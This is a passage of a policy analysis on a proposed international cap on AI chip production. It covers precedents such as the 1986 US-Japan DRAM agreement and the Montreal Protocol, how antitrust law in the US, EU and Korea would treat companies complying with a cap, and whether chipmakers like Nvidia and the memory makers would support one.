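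Outside pressure made companies comply. In April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed companies what could happen if they ignored the ministry. By November, the United States was satisfied that the dumping had stopped and removed the part of the tariffs it had imposed in response to dumping.

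### Prices and profits after 1986

DRAM prices usually fell quickly after a new chip came out. But the price of a 256K chip, which stored about 256,000 bits, rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 from the next-generation 1M chip alone.

The limits were only part of the cause, because demand for computers was also booming. Irwin names both causes and notes that by 1988 the production cuts had affected how much new capacity companies built. Market power also seems to have mattered. The same minimum-price system covered EPROMs, another type of memory, but their price did not surge. Several American companies still made EPROMs, and Japanese producers had a much smaller share of that market.

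Japanese companies may also have learned to cooperate. MITI intervened less from 1989, yet DRAM prices in the United States stayed well above the official minimums. Kala Krishna had argued that trade limits can help rivals avoid competing without an explicit agreement.

Irwin cites rough estimates by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that buyers lost $1.2 billion, foreign producers gained $835 million (about 70 percent of the buyers' loss), and American producers gained $260 million. The American gain went mainly to Micron and Texas Instruments, the only two American companies that still sold DRAMs to others. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

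Japanese computer makers benefited too. The minimum prices did not apply inside Japan, so these companies paid less for memory than their foreign rivals (Baldwin 1994, *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*). Baldwin concludes that the agreement did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry.

### How South Korea entered the market

South Korean companies could sell at any price and make as many chips as they were able to. Higher prices made it easier for them to earn money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. South Korea's share of DRAM sales rose from 3 percent in 1987 to nearly 19 percent in 1991, while Japan's fell from almost 80 percent to 57 percent. In a $7 billion market, the share Japan lost was worth about $1.6 billion in 1991 sales. By the mid-1990s the two countries' shares were about equal.

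The agreement probably sped up South Korea's rise, but the rise had other causes too. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes how Toshiba and other leading companies moved to newer memory in 1987 and 1988, which left older chips scarce. Samsung concentrated on the 256K chip and made 320 billion won, or roughly $400 million, in profit in one year. The Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* attributes Samsung's recovery from earlier losses to a boom in personal computers. South Korea's government also supported chip research, and Samsung belonged to a conglomerate that could afford years of losses.

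These explanations are compatible. A company that must limit its output has more reason to concentrate on its most valuable products, as Japanese carmakers did. If MITI's limits encouraged Toshiba to stop making older chips sooner, they helped create the shortage that made Samsung profitable.

High prices did not bring American companies back to making DRAM. In 1989 several computer and chip companies proposed a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories. A new factory needed customers who would stay after the shortage ended, and the venture collapsed in January 1990 because large buyers such as Apple would not invest or promise to buy its chips.

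American chip buyers attacked the agreement instead. They had complained since 1986, when minimum prices based on old cost data almost doubled the price of a 256K chip within weeks. But they had little influence until IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobbying group in 1989. The chipmakers compromised with them, and a new agreement in 1991 dropped the minimum prices. A trade panel had already ruled in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of prices on exports to other countries broke international rules.

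### How AI chips compare

The table compares the conditions under each limit with those of a worldwide AI chip cap.

| Limit | Producers | Could others enter? | Who enforced it | Supply outside the limit | How the level was set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil | Thousands | Yes, by drilling | State and federal governments | Other states and, at first, imports | Regulator's forecast of demand |
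| OPEC | About a dozen governments | Yes | Mainly Saudi Arabia | About two-thirds of world output | Members' agreement |
| US tobacco | Many thousands | Only with a quota | US government | Foreign growers | Formula based on demand |
| Japanese cars | A few large companies | Yes, with American factories | MITI | American and European cars | Negotiation |
| DRAM | A few large companies | Yes, in South Korea | MITI, under threat of US tariffs | South Korean and American chips | US price floors |
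| AI chips | A few at each stage | With difficulty | Treaty inspectors | Countries outside the treaty and chips already in use | Safety regulators |

Cheating on a chip cap would be harder than cheating on Texas's oil limits, because inspectors could count most AI chips at a handful of factories, while Texas had to watch thousands of wells. Companies would also be slower to add unnecessary capacity, since a chip factory takes years to build and a well can take weeks. But each unnecessary factory would cost billions of dollars, so a rule that gave larger quotas to companies with more capacity could waste even more money than unnecessary drilling did in Texas.

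OPEC is a poor guide to how companies would behave, because its members are sovereign states, whereas a chipmaker has to obey its government. It is a better guide to how governments might behave. A country with idle factories and waiting customers could leave a chip treaty, as the UAE left OPEC. But it would have more to lose than an oil producer, because it could be cut off from the foreign machines, parts and service its factories need.

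Tobacco quotas shrank because prices rose and buyers could import tobacco instead. A worldwide cap would leave AI companies with fewer alternatives, and demand for chips has been growing. The transitional gains trap could still apply. If chip permits were tradable, new companies would have to buy them at full price. Even without permit trading, the gain would go to people who owned Nvidia or SK hynix shares when governments announced a profitable cap. Later investors would pay more for them and earn a normal return.

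Japanese carmakers could sell elsewhere or build factories in America, but a worldwide cap on chips would rule out both options. The carmakers could also improve their cars, and chip designers could similarly improve their chips under a limit on the number sold.

The 1986 agreement involved the same industry, but it began in a slump, when memory makers were losing money. A cap introduced now would begin in a boom, so they would give up much more profit on each chip they didn't sell. Samsung and SK hynix, whose predecessors profited outside the agreement, now lead the DRAM market and would be subject to the cap.

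China could take over the outsider's role if it did not join the treaty. It already makes some AI chips and memory, and scarcity elsewhere would raise the prices it could charge. But South Korean companies had help that Chinese companies now lack. Samsung acquired early DRAM technology from Micron, and South Korean chipmakers bought most of their machines from Japan. American, Dutch and Japanese export controls now keep many of the best machines out of China. If China joined and the treaty held, no country would be well placed to repeat South Korea's rise.

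Some earlier limits also left room for demand to grow. Texas regulators allowed more production when refiners needed more oil, and Japan's car limit rose by 37 percent in four years. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is closer to a safety cap, because governments reduced output regardless of demand. A chip cap intended to prevent breakout could also stay fixed even if demand doubled.

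## Would companies obeying a cap be safe from antitrust law?

Companies would probably be safe if they only obeyed production limits that governments had set and enforced. They would be at much greater risk if they worked out the limits among themselves, even if officials encouraged them to. Antitrust law would still apply to decisions the cap left to the companies, such as prices and the output of uncapped chips.

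### Why rivals may not agree to make less

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain American trade. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an agreement to restrict output just as illegal as price-fixing. Companies proved to have made such an agreement cannot defend it by arguing that their prices were reasonable or that they needed it to avoid ruinous competition. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, and companies face fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offense. Buyers can also sue for three times the overcharge.

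A concern for safety is no defense either. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because only Congress could decide that competition was too risky. Chipmakers that privately agreed to make fewer chips to slow AI down would probably lose too.

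### The DRAM cartel

American and European authorities have punished several DRAM makers for colluding between 1998 and 2002 on the prices they charged large computer makers. The Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) describes how employees agreed on prices with competitors and then exchanged sales information to check that everyone kept to those prices.

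| Company | US fine | EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | €145.7 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | $185 million | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | $160 million | €56.7 million |
| Elpida | $84 million | €8.5 million, jointly with NEC and Hitachi |
| Micron | None | None |

American prosecutors had charged 18 people by April 2007, according to the Department of Justice (2007). Most of those convicted agreed to prison terms of four to 14 months. A Samsung vice president received the longest term, and no foreign defendant had previously received a longer one for price-fixing in the United States.

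The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) announced fines totaling €331 million for nine producers. A tenth, Micron, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission in 2002. Secret cartels are fragile because the first member to inform is rewarded. A legal cap would not have this weakness, which is one reason it could be worth more to producers than a private agreement to make the same number of chips.

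### Cuts without proof of an agreement

Rivals may lawfully make the same decision if they make it separately. Each of the three large memory makers, for example, can see when the others cut production and may choose to follow. American courts call this conscious parallelism. Buyers who sue without direct evidence of an agreement must point to "plus factors," additional facts that suggest one.

In March 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by buyers who alleged that chipmakers had restricted DRAM supply from 2016 to 2018. The court found that parallel cuts alone did not plausibly suggest an agreement. Two months later it refused to revive the suit, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won’t Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) from O’Melveny, the law firm that represented Samsung.

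In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses went further in *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*, accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, the memory in phones, computers and ordinary servers. They allege that prices rose 697 percent in 18 months while none of the three meaningfully expanded conventional capacity. The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

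Judge Noël Wise of the federal court in Northern California disagreed and refused to dismiss the case on November 14. The table is based on LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

| Allegation | Wise's view at this stage |
|---|---|
| All three cut output from late 2022 | Parallel, although Samsung acted about four and a half months after the others |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Parallel, but not enough by itself |
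| They locked in long-term HBM contracts, and Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial | Suggests an agreement |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided within one quarter to stop making DDR4, an older but widely used memory | Suggests an agreement |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical vetting questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
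| They stopped making DDR3, a still older type | Not parallel, since Micron kept making it |
| They signaled plans in public statements and met at trade conferences | No help to the buyers |

The test for most of these was whether a company would have taken a serious risk by acting alone. Moving to HBM was not risky, because the buyers alleged that HBM was already more profitable when the shift began. Wise found it harder to see why a company would turn down long-term contracts for conventional DRAM, as Samsung and SK hynix reportedly did, or fail to expand at record prices, unless it knew that its rivals would do the same. The companies said that booming AI demand explained the vetting questions, but she replied that the questions began years after the boom did.

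The ruling only allows the case to continue. Wise had to assume that the allegations were true, and Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* notes that she has not found the companies guilty. Their formal answers are due on December 7, and the first case management conference is set for January 12, 2027. The buyers still have to prove an agreement and persuade the court to let them represent other buyers. The companies can still present evidence for innocent explanations, including that they feared Chinese competition in DDR4, a claim Wise set aside partly because it was not in the complaint.

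If governments capped HBM, the three companies would have an obvious lawful reason to limit HBM at the same time, but not to limit conventional DRAM. If all three left the capacity freed by the cap idle, buyers could cite that as evidence of collusion, much as they now cite the delayed plants.

### When American law requires the limit

Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law, but a treaty might not do so by itself. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States internationally without becoming law that American courts can enforce. Unless a chip treaty clearly took effect as American law on its own, Congress would have to pass a statute to carry it out.

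Approval from officials protects companies from antitrust law less reliably than a statute does. In 1935 and 1936, major American oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep its price up. They had started planning the purchases under a New Deal program, but the Supreme Court struck down the law behind that program in 1935. The companies argued that government officials had known of the purchases and approved them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court upheld their antitrust convictions anyway, because Congress had not given those officials the power to grant immunity.

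Steelmakers faced a similar problem. From 1969, Japanese and European companies limited their steel exports to the United States at the State Department's request. Consumers Union sued, and in 1973 a federal judge said that the president had no power to exempt the companies from antitrust law. An appeals court later set that statement aside because Consumers Union had dropped its antitrust claim. Congress was worried enough to protect the steelmakers from antitrust liability in the Trade Act of 1974.

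American states can also replace competition with regulation. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that made raisin growers hand over 70 percent of their crop to a committee that controlled its sale. Growers had asked for the program and voted for it, but the state adopted and enforced it. Companies can therefore help design a limit without losing protection, if a government makes the final decision.

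In *Midcal* (1980), the Court held that a state can shield private companies from antitrust law only if it clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do under that policy. The Court struck down a California system that required wine producers to set resale prices and punished merchants who charged less, because no official reviewed the prices. In 2015 the Court applied the supervision requirement to a North Carolina dental board that had told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practicing dentists.

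This doctrine, called state-action immunity, would rarely apply directly to a chip cap. Arizona could perhaps use it to limit production at TSMC's factories there, but the state has no power over the factories in Taiwan. *Midcal* is more useful as a warning about how governments divide the total, which the MIRI draft doesn't specify. If national governments let the companies divide it, or a board run by their executives, the arrangement would look a lot like California's wine-pricing system.

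### When a foreign government requires it

Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC could argue in an American court that their own governments had required them to obey the cap. Lawyers call this defense foreign sovereign compulsion. It overlaps with international comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws.

The closest test is a 2005 case in which American buyers accused four Chinese vitamin C companies of fixing prices and restricting exports. According to A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Takes A Second Look At Chinese Vitamin C Price-fixing Case* (2021), there was no real dispute that the companies had done this. The question was whether Chinese law had required them to. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that it had, but the buyers replied that China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it no longer managed vitamin C exports.

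The trial judge sided with the buyers, and a jury awarded damages in 2013. The Second Circuit's *In Re* (2016) threw out the verdict because the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2018, ruling that courts should consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. The Second Circuit reached the same result in 2021, by two votes to one. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) reports that the decision overturned a $148 million judgment against two exporters.

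The exporters won, but it took 16 years, and they would have lost if one vote had gone the other way. *Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham University law journal, calls the result a "grave precedent" for Americans harmed by foreign companies.

A company has a much weaker case if its government merely allowed the conduct. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law permitted the agreements Americans were suing them over. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreements.

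When Japan limited car exports in 1981, it took care to order the limits rather than request them. The US attorney general wrote to Japan's ambassador that American antitrust law would probably not penalize carmakers for obeying limits their government had ordered. Under the 1986 chip agreement, Japan's trade ministry could only ask memory makers to cut production, so the companies would have had a harder time claiming they were compelled. A Korean statute with penalties would likewise protect Samsung far better than an informal request from a ministry.

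If the United States had joined the treaty, foreign companies would have a stronger defense than the vitamin C exporters had. The Justice Department could tell the court that it supported the limits, and judges would have little reason to treat the limits as an attack on American buyers.

### The suits against OPEC

American buyers have repeatedly failed to use antitrust law against OPEC. The International Association of Machinists, a labor union, sued OPEC and its members in 1978. The trial judge ruled that the member countries were immune because they were acting as governments. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case on a different ground, the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge what foreign governments officially do in their own territory.

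In 2001, Prewitt Enterprises, an Alabama fuel retailer, won a court order telling OPEC to stop coordinating oil output for a year, after OPEC failed to appear in court. The judge withdrew the order once OPEC responded. An appeals court ruled in 2003 that Prewitt had never validly served OPEC with the lawsuit, because OPEC has its headquarters in Vienna and Austrian law required OPEC's consent to be served.

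*Spectrum Stores v. Citgo* (2011) is more relevant to chipmakers because the defendants were companies. Fuel retailers accused them of conspiring with OPEC members to restrict oil production. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case because deciding it would have required the court to judge other governments' oil policies and interfere with American diplomacy. However, those governments owned several of the defendants, whereas most large chipmakers have mainly private owners.

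Since 2000, some members of Congress have tried to remove OPEC's protection from antitrust suits with a bill called NOPEC. It has passed the House but has not become law. If the United States left a chip treaty and prices stayed high, Congress could consider a similar bill against the countries that remained.

### Europe and South Korea

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. It covers what companies choose to do, so they have a defense if a law leaves them no room to compete. A 2003 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows the limits of this defense. Italian law had required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production among them. The court ruled that Italy's competition authority had to disregard any national law that conflicted with EU competition rules. The authority could not punish companies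 for what the law had forced them to do before that decision, but it could punish them for carrying on afterward or for restricting competition more than the law required.

A Dutch or German law might therefore give chip companies only temporary protection in Europe. EU legislation would be safer. Government encouragement alone would not protect them. Irish beef processors agreed to cut their industry's capacity by about 25 percent after a study that the government helped commission recommended a reduction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the purpose of the agreement was to restrict competition, even though the industry had far too much capacity.

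South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act bans agreements to limit production but exempts legitimate conduct under other laws. Korean courts read the exemption narrowly, and informal guidance from a ministry is usually not enough to qualify. In 2005 the competition authority fined the telephone company KT more than 100 billion won for fixing the price of local calls with a rival, even though KT argued that it had been following the communications ministry's guidance.

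### What would remain risky

A cap is a maximum, so companies that agree to produce less than it allows would have no protection from antitrust law. Suppose governments limit two rivals in the invented market to 50 chips, and the rivals secretly agree to make only 40. The price rises from 50 to 60, and their combined profit rises from 1,500 to 1,600. Buyers overpay by 400 on the 40 chips, so triple damages would come to 1,200, which is 12 times the 100 the rivals gained. Ignoring fines and prison, the rivals would still expect to profit from the agreement if they thought their chance of losing in court was below one in 12.

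Companies would also have to be careful with production data. Inspectors need to know how much each company makes, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' global registry of chip volumes would require the same figures. But if rivals could see one another's current figures, the registry would help them collude, as secret exchanges of sales data helped the DRAM cartel. American agencies used to tell health care companies that, as a rule of thumb, they could safely share some kinds of data if it was more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. HBM data would have failed the test anyway, because only three companies make HBM and one of them has almost half the market.

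According to the FTC, competitors can invite scrutiny by discussing subjects such as capacity and production quotas. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would be discussing both if they met to agree on how they want a government to divide an HBM cap. They could reduce the risk by submitting separate proposals to officials. Nvidia and TSMC would face less risk negotiating with each other, because courts are usually more lenient toward agreements between a supplier and its customer.

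Antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask the government for a law that would hurt their customers or rivals, under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named for two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. Chipmakers could jointly urge Congress to adopt a tighter cap, even if they only wanted higher prices. American courts have disagreed about whether the doctrine also covers lobbying foreign governments, which would matter if many countries negotiated the cap by treaty.

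Companies may not, however, jointly hold back supply to get the law they want. The FTC challenged oil importers who agreed to stop selling lubricants in Puerto Rico to pressure the legislature into repealing an environmental fee. Chipmakers that cut shipments together to force governments to grant a more profitable quota could face the same charge.

Lobbying can be hard to tell from collusion. Scott Sheffield, who ran the oil company Pioneer Natural Resources, publicly asked Texas to restore its output limits in 2020. In 2024 the FTC accused him of trying to coordinate production with other American companies and with OPEC, citing hundreds of text messages with OPEC officials. The FTC barred him from the board of ExxonMobil, which was buying Pioneer. Sheffield denied wrongdoing, and in 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, dropped the order barring him because it thought the complaint had not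 described a violation. A chip executive who discussed output with both rivals and treaty officials could attract the same suspicion.

### What the implementing law would need to say

The safest law would have officials set each company's quota and punish any company that exceeded it. Officials could consult the companies but would need to make the final decision themselves and record their reasons. If companies could trade quotas, the law would have to authorize the trades and prevent companies from using them to divide up customers or fix prices.

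The law would also need an explicit exemption for companies that obeyed their quotas. Without one, a court would have to decide whether the cap conflicted with antitrust law so clearly that Congress must have meant the cap to prevail. A narrow exemption would leave the ban on price-fixing and private output agreements in force. Companies would give production data only to inspectors, who could publish totals after a delay. But because there are only three memory makers, each could still infer a good deal about the other two from a total.

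If governments wanted companies to plan some of the details together, they could use section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a model. It gives companies an antitrust defense when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the defense does not cover anything outside the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

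Every major country in the supply chain would need a similar law, because an American exemption would not bind European or Korean authorities. Each country would also have to decide whether its exemption covered conduct before the cap. Congress gave steelmakers a retroactive exemption in 1974, and memory makers would have a strong interest in getting one too if *Garciaguirre* were still in court.

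## Would producers support a cap?

Most chip producers would probably oppose a cap strict enough to stop the industry from growing. Some might support a looser one that applied to their own product and gave them free quotas. Memory makers are the most likely supporters, but no major chip producer appears to have endorsed a cap.

### Why companies sometimes want limits

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Besides subsidies, they want rules that keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or prevent price-cutting. He noted that the American airline regulator had not let any new company start a major route network since 1938. A chip cap would offer similar protection, because newcomers would need permits as well as factories.

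Stigler added that small companies tend to get more than their share of the benefits from this protection, because politicians have to please many companies. Under US oil import quotas, for example, small refiners received more import rights for their size than large ones did. Nvidia might similarly have to give up some permits to smaller designers.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could accept help from both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

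In a campaign for a chip cap, groups worried about superintelligence would be the Baptists, and any producer that expected to profit would be the bootlegger. MIRI does not seem to be counting on support from such producers. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they acknowledge that it does not yet have the political will behind it.

### Why they often fight limits anyway

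A company may want a cap but fear the level that governments will choose. In the invented market, two rivals earn a combined 1,422 without a cap, 1,600 with a cap of 40 chips and 1,200 with a cap of 20. If they think the two caps are equally likely, they expect to earn 1,400 under a cap, so they do better by opposing it. They expect to gain from supporting a cap only if they think the looser level is at least 56 percent likely. They would be even more cautious if a safety regulator could tighten the cap at any time.

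The desire for profit could lead chip producers to support a cap or to oppose it, depending on its terms. Cournot's two rivals each want to sell more, yet both would gain from a rule that limited their output. Some people who discuss AI safety online expect chip companies to spend their growing profits on fighting any limit, and one commenter predicted that the industry's lobbying budget would eventually exceed that of oil companies because its incentive is to sell as many chips as possible. That describes each company's incentive when it acts alone.

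### DuPont and the ozone layer

The closest precedent for producers supporting a limit on their own product involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company went from fighting limits to asking for them.

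In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont helped pay for more research and tried to persuade Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But consumers turned against CFC spray cans, and the US government banned most of them. European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans, so American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. They also had too much factory capacity, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

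In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped organize an industry group to oppose them. The threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on that search in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

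British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists concluded that rising CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and managers agreed that the world should hold production at its existing level. In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported international limits, which broke the industry's united opposition. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere too, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

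### How DuPont expected to profit

The Montreal Protocol offered DuPont a higher price for the CFCs it could still sell and a new market for their replacements.

The EPA gave American CFC producers free production allowances based on their 1986 output. Buyers could bear a higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. CFC prices reportedly rose by about 30 percent after the Montreal Protocol, and the EPA estimated that scarcity could bring producers between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion by 2000. But Congress took some of that gain with a tax that started at $1.37 a pound in 1990, more than the most common CFCs had cost. Demand also fell faster than DuPont expected, which made the remaining allowances less valuable.

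DuPont hoped to earn more from the substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it sold 100 pounds of CFCs at 60 cents a pound and made a profit of 5 cents a pound, or $5 in total. If it sold 40 pounds of a substitute at $3 a pound and made 30 cents a pound, its profit would rise to $12. Customers would pay $3 only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

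The expiry of DuPont's CFC patents does not seem to explain its support for the treaty, though this is a popular explanation. The original patents dated from the 1930s, so they had expired long before 1986, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. New technology did matter, because making the substitutes required difficult chemical engineering and factories that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which kept out smaller competitors. Developing countries wanted access to the technology, but in 1990 governments rejected mandatory licensing, so the large companies kept control of their patents and know-how.

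The plan only partly worked. Electronics makers had been among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, but instead of waiting for a substitute, they switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs.

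### Why DuPont changed its mind

Historians and participants disagree about how much profit influenced DuPont's 1988 decision. DuPont later told Congress that it had based the decision on the scientific consensus, and it did act within a week of the panel's report. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science was the whole reason. They argue that DuPont had been moving toward substitutes since 1986 and knew the report would lead to stricter rules.

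They also stress the threat of American regulation. DuPont preferred a treaty, which governments had weakened, to a strict national law that could have left European rivals free to take its customers again. A company may therefore support a cap that reduces its profits if it expects something worse. In the invented market, a monopolist earns 1,600 without a cap and 1,500 with a cap of 30. If it believes governments will otherwise impose a cap of 20, which would leave it with 1,200, it should support the cap of 30.

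Falkner puts more weight on what companies did after 1987, when their choice of technology influenced how quickly governments tightened the rules. The British company ICI moved decisively into hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer. DuPont and France's Atochem also expanded production of HCFCs. Most European governments later pushed for an early end to some HCFCs, while the United States and France were more reluctant.

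*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, takes the harshest view. It argues that the chemical industry used the Montreal Protocol to protect its profits, since the treaty allowed HCFCs until 2040 and CFCs in developing countries until 2010.

### What chipmakers lack

DuPont gave up CFCs for substitutes that it expected to be more profitable. CFC production was growing by only a few percent a year, and the main CFCs had thin profit margins. Nvidia's sales are growing fast, its margins are high, and it has nothing comparable to sell in place of AI chips. Chips are also a large part of the cost of AI services, so customers would have far more reason to resist higher prices than refrigerator makers did.

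Nvidia could sell more powerful chips under a limit on the number of chips, which is the nearest thing to a substitute, but the MIRI draft's research limits would make that difficult.

A treaty could also create a replacement market by requiring data centers to scrap their existing chips and buy new ones with built-in monitoring. Producers could then sell millions of chips without adding to the total in use, and might support the treaty for that reason. The MIRI draft instead calls for finding existing chips and monitoring them where they are.

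Memory makers are closer to DuPont's position because they can switch from HBM to ordinary memory, though a cap could make that switch less profitable.

### What chip companies have lobbied for

So far, Nvidia has lobbied mainly for freedom to sell to more customers. It publicly attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework in January 2025. Later that year it fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

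Supporters of the act said it would ease shortages at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). CCE Online News reported that Microsoft and Amazon backed the act because they wanted to be sure of getting chips. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive Americans of anything. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* reports that the company blamed such rules on "A.I. doomers," though Republicans had proposed them. Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

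Congress left the act out of its annual defense bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win," but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* noted that China's own restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips made the win much less valuable.

The next dispute was over the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,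 Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, governments should be wary of relying on producers' claims about whether a cap is enforceable.

Nvidia has since lost ground on export controls. Mills reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to remove or soften limits on sales to China in the next defense bill (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). The scandal around Jensen Huang then made Congress more likely to act, according to Reuters (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced an expansion of its own export control program (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). Three days later, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export bills to the defense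 package. The bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

This record is only indirect evidence about a cap. An export ban takes away customers without making chips scarcer elsewhere, so a company could oppose it and still welcome a worldwide limit on output. But Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act at a time when it could probably have sold the same chips to Americans. That suggests it cares a great deal about keeping markets open for later years, when it can make more chips, and a lasting cap would restrict its sales most in those years.

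### How much they spend

Nvidia spends little on lobbying for a company of its size. The table shows federal lobbying spending in 2025. The Nvidia data come from *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026), and the rest come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million |
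| Alphabet | $13.1 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million |

Nvidia's total was about seven times what it spent in 2024, but still only about 0.004 percent of its operating profit. The company could have afforded far more, so higher chip profits would not necessarily lead to more lobbying. NVIDIA (2026) reported another $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026 and named the Chip Security Act among the bills it had lobbied on. In the second quarter, the AI company Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

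These filings may miss some of Nvidia's influence. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a nearly $10.5 million campaign to preserve the industry's sales to China, partly by directing lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of that total in the public filings. Huang's meetings with President Trump and members of Congress may have mattered more than the money.

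### Restraint without a cap

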